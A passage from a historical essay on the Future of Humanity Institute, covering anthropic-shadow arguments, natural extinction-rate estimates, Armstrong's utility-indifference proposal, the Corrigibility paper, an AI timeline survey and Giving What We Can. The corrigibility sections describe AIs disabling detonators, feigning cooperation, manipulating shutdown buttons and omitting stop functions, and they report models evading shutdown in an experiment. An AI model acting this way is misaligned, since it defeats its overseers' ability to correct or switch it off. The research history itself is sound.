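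Suppose we have counted k disasters and want to estimate α. We compare the formula's value for different values of α. The last factor doesn't contain α, so it shrinks every result by the same proportion and doesn't affect the comparison. With two disasters in four occasions, the best-supported value of α is 0.5, whether the disasters are harmless or kill everyone nine times out of ten. On the paper's own formula, then, selection doesn't change the estimate of how often disasters strike. It does affect the estimate of β, since people who have survived several disasters have reason to think that such disasters are often survivable.

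"Anthropic Shadow" does not remark on this about α. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of α and β as equally probable, and correctly gives the overall chance of k disasters and survival as 1/((1+k)(1+N)). Bayes' rule then requires dividing by that number, but the next equation multiplies by it, so the factor seems to have been printed upside down. For four occasions and two disasters, this makes the result 225 times too small for every α and β, so the best estimate doesn't change.

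The bias comes from taking survival for granted, which requires dividing the formula by the total chance of survival. Adding up the formula over every possible k gives that total, which simplifies to (1−αβ)^N. Because it contains α, dividing by it changes which α is best supported, and the dispute is about whether to divide. Suppose that disasters are lethal nine times in ten and that one occasion in 11 had a disaster. The best-supported α is then 1/11 without the division and 1/2 with it, which is 5.5 times as high.

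### Survival as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that we should not divide. People who divide take our survival as given, but it is evidence that disasters are rare.

The smallest possible case has one period, Q = 0.1 and no eruption in the record. Compare two hypotheses about P:

| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.55 | 0.91 |
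| Chance of no eruption, given survival | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| Chance of both | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Judged by the middle row alone, the quiet record is very weak evidence for P = 0.1. But survival was also more probable if P = 0.1. Multiplying the two rows gives 0.5 and 0.9, which are the chances of no eruption, 1 − P. If the hypotheses started out equally probable, P = 0.1 ends up at 64%, compared with 52% using only the middle row.

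Thomas accepts the 5.5 if we already know that P is 0.5. Survivors should then expect to find eruptions in only one period out of 11. But that doesn't mean survivors who find eruptions in one period out of 11 should infer that P is 0.5. A population would have about a 1 in 700 chance of lasting 11 periods if P were 0.5, compared with 39% if P were 1/11. Thomas compares the mistake to judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

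But Thomas doubts it matters that we could never have found a fatal eruption in our own past. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both study the Earth's geological record. Jill could have found a dead planet, so the Earth's survival is evidence to her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about the Earth's history that Jill knows, including that Jack lives there. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no way for that to be evidence about how often fatal eruptions happen.

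The fishing net is misleading for a similar reason. We assume that the size of its holes has nothing to do with the fish in this pond. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish there, large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. Our existence is more like a net designed for the pond, because whether we exist depends on how often disasters strike.

Thomas expects more resistance on the number of observers. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and on some views that affects what we should believe. Suppose a man doesn't know who he is, and then learns that he is Jacob. He had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in a world of 10 people and a 1 in 100 chance in a world of 100, so the news favours the smaller world by a factor of ten. The doomsday argument uses similar reasoning to conclude that humanity will probably end sooner than we would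 otherwise think. Thomas answers that we should match our beliefs to the known chances in ordinary situations, as everyone does with coins, and not let the strange case of a person with no idea who he is overrule this. That is reasonable, but it won't persuade somebody who finds the doomsday argument convincing.

### What would bring the shadow back

Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He imagined that each disaster, instead of risking extinction, had some chance of harmlessly turning the sky green forever. People under a blue sky will have seen fewer disasters than average, but the blue sky is also evidence that disasters are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

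Jonas Moss, commenting on the post, objected that we can never find ourselves in a world where we don't exist, so we have to take our existence as given. Crisford answered with a thought experiment about two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If you learn nothing from surviving, you should have no preference between keeping the gun and switching for a second round. But people who switch face each gun once and have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of living through both rounds, while people who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance. Moss was persuaded and withdrew the defence, though he was still "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

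Many people share that discomfort. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) discusses it in connection with the origin of life. The paper grants that selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but argues that selection doesn't explain why there is any life at all.

A better defence supposes that there are very many inhabited planets. Some would then survive whatever the rate of disasters, so the existence of survivors would be unsurprising. The defence also needs a reference class, the group of observers from which we treat ourselves as a random draw. If ours contains only observers at the same stage of their planet's history as we are, everyone in it is a survivor, so only the middle row of the table is relevant and the shadow is real.

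Crisford found that the anthropic shadow disappears if the reference class is any wider. If the class includes people who lived earlier, a high rate of disasters makes it surprising to find ourselves this late, which restores the missing evidence. The result is the ordinary estimate plus the doomsday argument. The main alternative to reference classes, the self-indication assumption, treats our existence as evidence that there are many observers, and it gives no shadow either. It is also unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. Bostrom himself had proposed in *Anthropic Bias* that a respectable argument of this kind should not depend much on the choice of reference class, but the anthropic shadow depends on it heavily.

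The general theory is still unsettled. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that we take into account both that the particular observer doing the reasoning exists and that this observer was selected from a pool of others whose data nobody analysed. No one seems to have replied directly to Thomas in print. As things stand, the critics have the stronger case, because the shadow appears only with one narrow and rather arbitrary reference class.

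If they are right, Hut and Rees were correct to count our survival as evidence. Thomas also redoes Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation using all the evidence, including the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay in our region. This raises the 95% limit on τ from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years, so Tegmark and Bostrom's precautions against the bias had made the universe look somewhat more dangerous than the evidence warranted.

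### How often nature would kill us

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied these ideas to the human species. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ from all natural causes, known and unknown, so that the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they ruled out any higher rate. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so they called any rate above that unlikely. If the count starts at the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

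They tested how much the anthropic shadow could bias their limits on the extinction rate. A species may need a long time to become capable of studying its own past, in which case any species that does so will find a long past. If that ability arrives by a single chance step, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that gain the ability are those that gain it early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step after a million, the species that survived to take it would on average be only about 1,000 years old, so humanity's 200,000-year past would still be hard to explain.

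The bias becomes severe only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, we could learn nothing from our record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks that even in this extreme case the original limits stay the same once the calculation includes all the evidence, because our ancestors had to survive for however long the ability took to develop, and their survival is evidence too.

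Other evidence fits the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and one of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One recent estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years on average. That would exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit if every such eruption caused human extinction. But Toba was the worst eruption of the past 2 million years, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

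None of this covers dangers that our ancestors didn't face. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, his lower estimate would put the risk of extinction that year at 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought possible.

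## The turn to AI and the first ties with effective altruism

FHI's two papers of 2010 were mostly about dangers from nature and from physics experiments, but Bostrom was already working on a book that would turn the institute toward AI. According to Sandberg, he began it in 2009 as a book on existential risk and found that the chapter on artificial intelligence kept growing. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Much of the book is about how people could keep control of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field.

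### Dating the turn

Bostrom had long been interested in AI. He studied it as an undergraduate, and in a 1997 paper he predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. In 2003 he described the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that is asked to improve a paperclip factory and ends up turning the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip plants. Yudkowsky contributed an essay on AI to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Even so, Sandberg writes that the danger from AI "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research" before Bostrom's book.

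The histories differ a little on when this changed. Ough writes that Bostrom started the book in the early 2010s, as AI research was coming out of a long slump. Sandberg gives 2009, in an account he wrote 15 years later. The evidence from the time is mixed. The events in FHI's achievement report were still mostly about enhancement, but its *Archived Papers* lists only one technical report numbered for 2010, and it is about controlling an AI.

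The next firm date is January 2011, when FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference (14–17 January, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*). Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, an AI company he had just co-founded, and participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom must have written much of that manuscript in 2010 or earlier, which supports Sandberg's date.

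After the conference, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong (2011) and Daniel Dewey (2012) to work on technical AI safety. A new Martin School programme on future technology brought in more money. A study group at the institute discussed Bostrom's chapters as he wrote them, and some members turned the discussions into their own papers.

### An AI that doesn't mind being blown up

Armstrong wrote the 2010 technical report, *Utility indifference*, the year before FHI hired him. In it, he imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who will blow it up at the first hint of betrayal. The explosives may not help much, because a very intelligent AI that planned to betray people would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong wanted to remove the AI's reason for taking control of them.

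He assumed that the AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and that it chooses the action with the highest expected number. The obvious fix, giving destruction the same value as a successful betrayal, requires programmers to know what counts as betrayal and how much the AI values it. If they knew that, they could set the value of betrayal to zero instead.

Armstrong's method needs less knowledge. The detonator contains a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. If X = 1, which is nearly certain, the explosives go off. If X = 0, they fail. Take any history of the world up to the measurement, and let U₁ and U₀ be the average utilities that the AI expects after that history if X comes out as 1 or as 0. The new utility function v changes the old one, u, only in the worlds where X = 1:

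v = u − U₁ + U₀

Subtracting U₁ cancels the utility the AI expected from being blown up, and adding U₀ replaces it with the utility the AI expected from surviving. Both results of the measurement are now worth U₀ on average, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds.

For example, suppose the guard is about to press the button, and the explosives work 99% of the time. The AI values survival at 100 and destruction at 0. Disabling the detonator would guarantee its survival but lower its utility by 1.

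| | Leave the detonator alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Original utility | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Adjusted utility | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 | 100 − 1 = 99 |

The AI disables the detonator under its original utility function, but under the adjusted one it leaves the detonator alone because disabling it isn't worth the effort, so the guard can still destroy the AI.

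Armstrong had also posted the idea on LessWrong, as *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. One commenter pointed out that the AI would behave as if it were certain the explosives would fail, and suggested giving it that belief instead. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same, but he didn't want an AI to believe something impossible, partly because it might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why.

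The same reader then made a more damaging point. The AI would still care about any other way the guard could stop it, such as cutting its power, so it would pretend to cooperate until it could survive anything people might do. Armstrong granted that the explosives might then make little difference, though he thought the AI might deal with the other threats first, which would give people some time.

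Armstrong saw more promise in using indifference on an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Such an AI might choose its answers for their effect on the people who read them. He proposed sending each answer through a channel with a tiny chance of erasing it, and making the AI indifferent to whether that happened. It would then choose its answers as if nobody were going to read them.

FHI was already preparing a paper on this kind of system. Armstrong's report cites "Oracle AI", by Armstrong, Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg, as upcoming. Bostrom's best-known paper on the goals of AI, "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), argued that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and that AIs with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. Armstrong had already assumed something like this in his 2010 scenario, and he cited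 earlier work by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

Armstrong himself listed several problems. X has to be truly random, because if the AI could work out the result in advance, calculating the correction might mean dividing zero by zero. People probably could not sort possible worlds by their histories, so the AI would have to, which is risky. An AI that rewrote its own code would probably keep the correction but might find a way around it, such as by valuing betrayal more in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

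### What "Corrigibility" found lacking

Five years later, Armstrong and three co-authors from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of the Singularity Institute, wrote a critique of the method. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. The paper set five requirements for a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent anyone from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. Any new agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the original AI should pursue its normal goal.

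They gave the AI a normal utility function, U_N, for when nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility function, U_S, for when somebody does. They then added a correction to U_S that depends on the AI's earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E stands for the expected value. As in Armstrong's report, the correction cancels the value the AI expects in one case and replaces it with the value it expects in the other. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any value to make the press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults.

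One problem concerns new agents that the AI creates. Suppose the AI is writing software to run construction machinery. Its project is worth 100 without a stop function and 99 with one. If the machines keep running after a shutdown command, U_S assigns this −1,000. The correction replaces the −1,000 with 100, so the AI expects 100 without the stop function and 99 with it, whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore leaves the function out, however large the penalty. This is hard to fix because the method is designed to make the AI act exactly as it normally would until someone presses the button, and normally it would have no use for a stop function.

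Soares and colleagues call the other fault "managing the news". The AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches the toss. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value when the button isn't pressed is then 10, so the AI also receives 10 as compensation after tails. The arm raises its expected utility from 5 to 10 without changing the coin. An AI that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

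A reader had raised almost the same objection in 2010, about an AI that buys a lottery ticket and arranges to die if it loses. Armstrong replied that his correction compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement. If the AI has lost the lottery, it has lost in both worlds being compared, so its compensation for dying is the value of surviving after a loss. The reader accepted this. The same reply works for the coin, so the second fault arises because the 2015 model simplified the method by averaging over every case in which nobody presses the button.

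Armstrong's 2010 design has a form of the first fault. If the detonator in the earlier example broke, the AI would leave it broken, because repairing it would take resources and bring the AI no benefit. Soares and colleagues say that a newer version by Armstrong gives the AI a reason to keep its successors under control, but that the AI still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

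Later researchers have made some progress. *Human Control* (2023) describes a related method, "causal indifference", that gives an AI reason to prepare for shutdown commands and to avoid building agents that ignore them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to alter any goal so that it meets four of the five requirements, and adds an extension for the requirement about new agents.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem supports fears of extinction as strongly as many people think. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an AI may have several goals, and that a catastrophe would badly harm some of them, such as human welfare. Such an AI might have good reason to accept being shut down before it caused a catastrophe.

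He also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then stopped the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Some AI systems do resist being switched off, as Armstrong had assumed, but Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake in the experiment, and clearer instructions mostly solved the problem.

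### The survey of January 2011

On 16 January, during the Winter Intelligence Conference, FHI asked participants when they expected human-level AI. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and from academic fields as varied as physics and literature.

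The form defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents estimated the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Answers for the 50% date ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never happen.

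Many respondents put a lot of weight on both extremely good and extremely bad consequences. Their median estimate gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did.

Sandberg and Bostrom called this an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised taking it with "a large grain of salt". But the group wasn't unusually optimistic. At a 2009 conference of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that a machine could pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) was 2040.

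The year 2050 also appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked a different question. AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the survey's panel also had to agree that AGI existed.

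The 2026 dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% date would be later, probably in the late 2050s, since they gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if AGI comes this century. The 2011 question did not assume this, although its medians may leave out the few people who answered "never". The 2026 definition is also in most ways harder to meet, so the same experts might well have given an earlier date under the 2011 definition. The matching dates are therefore poor evidence that expectations have stayed the same for 15 years.

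### Giving What We Can

While Bostrom was starting his book, Ord was working on poverty. He had read the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord looked for the charities that did the most good for the money and found that the best ones treated neglected diseases in poor countries. He decided to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance.

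In 2009 Toby Ord met Will Crouch, a graduate student with similar ideas about giving who later changed his name to William MacAskill. According to Ough, they had coffee in a graveyard and talked for five hours about why people should give and how to do it well. That November they launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

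The society launched at Balliol College, Oxford, and volunteers ran it at first. Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity* reported that Ord, who earned £30,000 a year, expected to give away two-thirds of his future earnings. Twenty-two others had also signed, including Singer and Ord's wife. Within a year, according to Giving What We Can, the society had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million between them.

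The original pledge was only about poverty, so donations to research on human extinction would not have counted. Cherwell's *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity* quoted the pledge at the time, in which members recognised that they could do "a significant amount of good in the developing world". Giving What We Can names ethicists such as Singer as Ord's inspiration.

Ord himself was the link with FHI in these years. Philanthropy Impact introduced him as an FHI researcher, while Giving What We Can's history calls him a philosopher at Balliol. In the same period he was a co-author of "Probing the Improbable" and of the planned paper on oracles. By 2010 he was working on both global poverty and extinction risk, but the society he had founded dealt only with poverty.

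The name "effective altruism" came later. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, set up a joint organisation in late 2011 and called it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre later had offices in Littlegate House, as FHI did, and the two worked together on a project about policy priorities.

Most statements about what FHI and effective altruists learned from each other were made later. Sandberg says that effective altruists adopted FHI's concern with existential risk and its habit of asking how present actions affect the very long run. The clearest confirmation from the effective altruist side comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with close ties to the movement, which became FHI's biggest donor. In a 2020 statement quoted in the University of Oxford's *AI*, it called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner".

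Open Philanthropy singled out Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", published in 2003, two years before FHI was founded. The paper argues that settling space could make room for an enormous number of good lives, so even a short delay would be a great loss, but losing the chance altogether would be far worse. It concludes that anyone who wants to do the most good should care more about preventing extinction than about speeding up progress. Open Philanthropy said the paper had been important in its early thinking about the long-run future, work on which received half of its funding by 2020. Oxford was collecting evidence of its research's influence for a national assessment, so the praise is unsurprising, but the funding gives it some weight.

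Sandberg says that effective altruism in turn led FHI to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the greatest difference. But he also quotes an April 2006 progress report in which Bostrom said FHI focused on questions "where new insights would bring the greatest payoff". That was three years before Ord met Crouch, so effective altruism can at most have strengthened a policy FHI already had.
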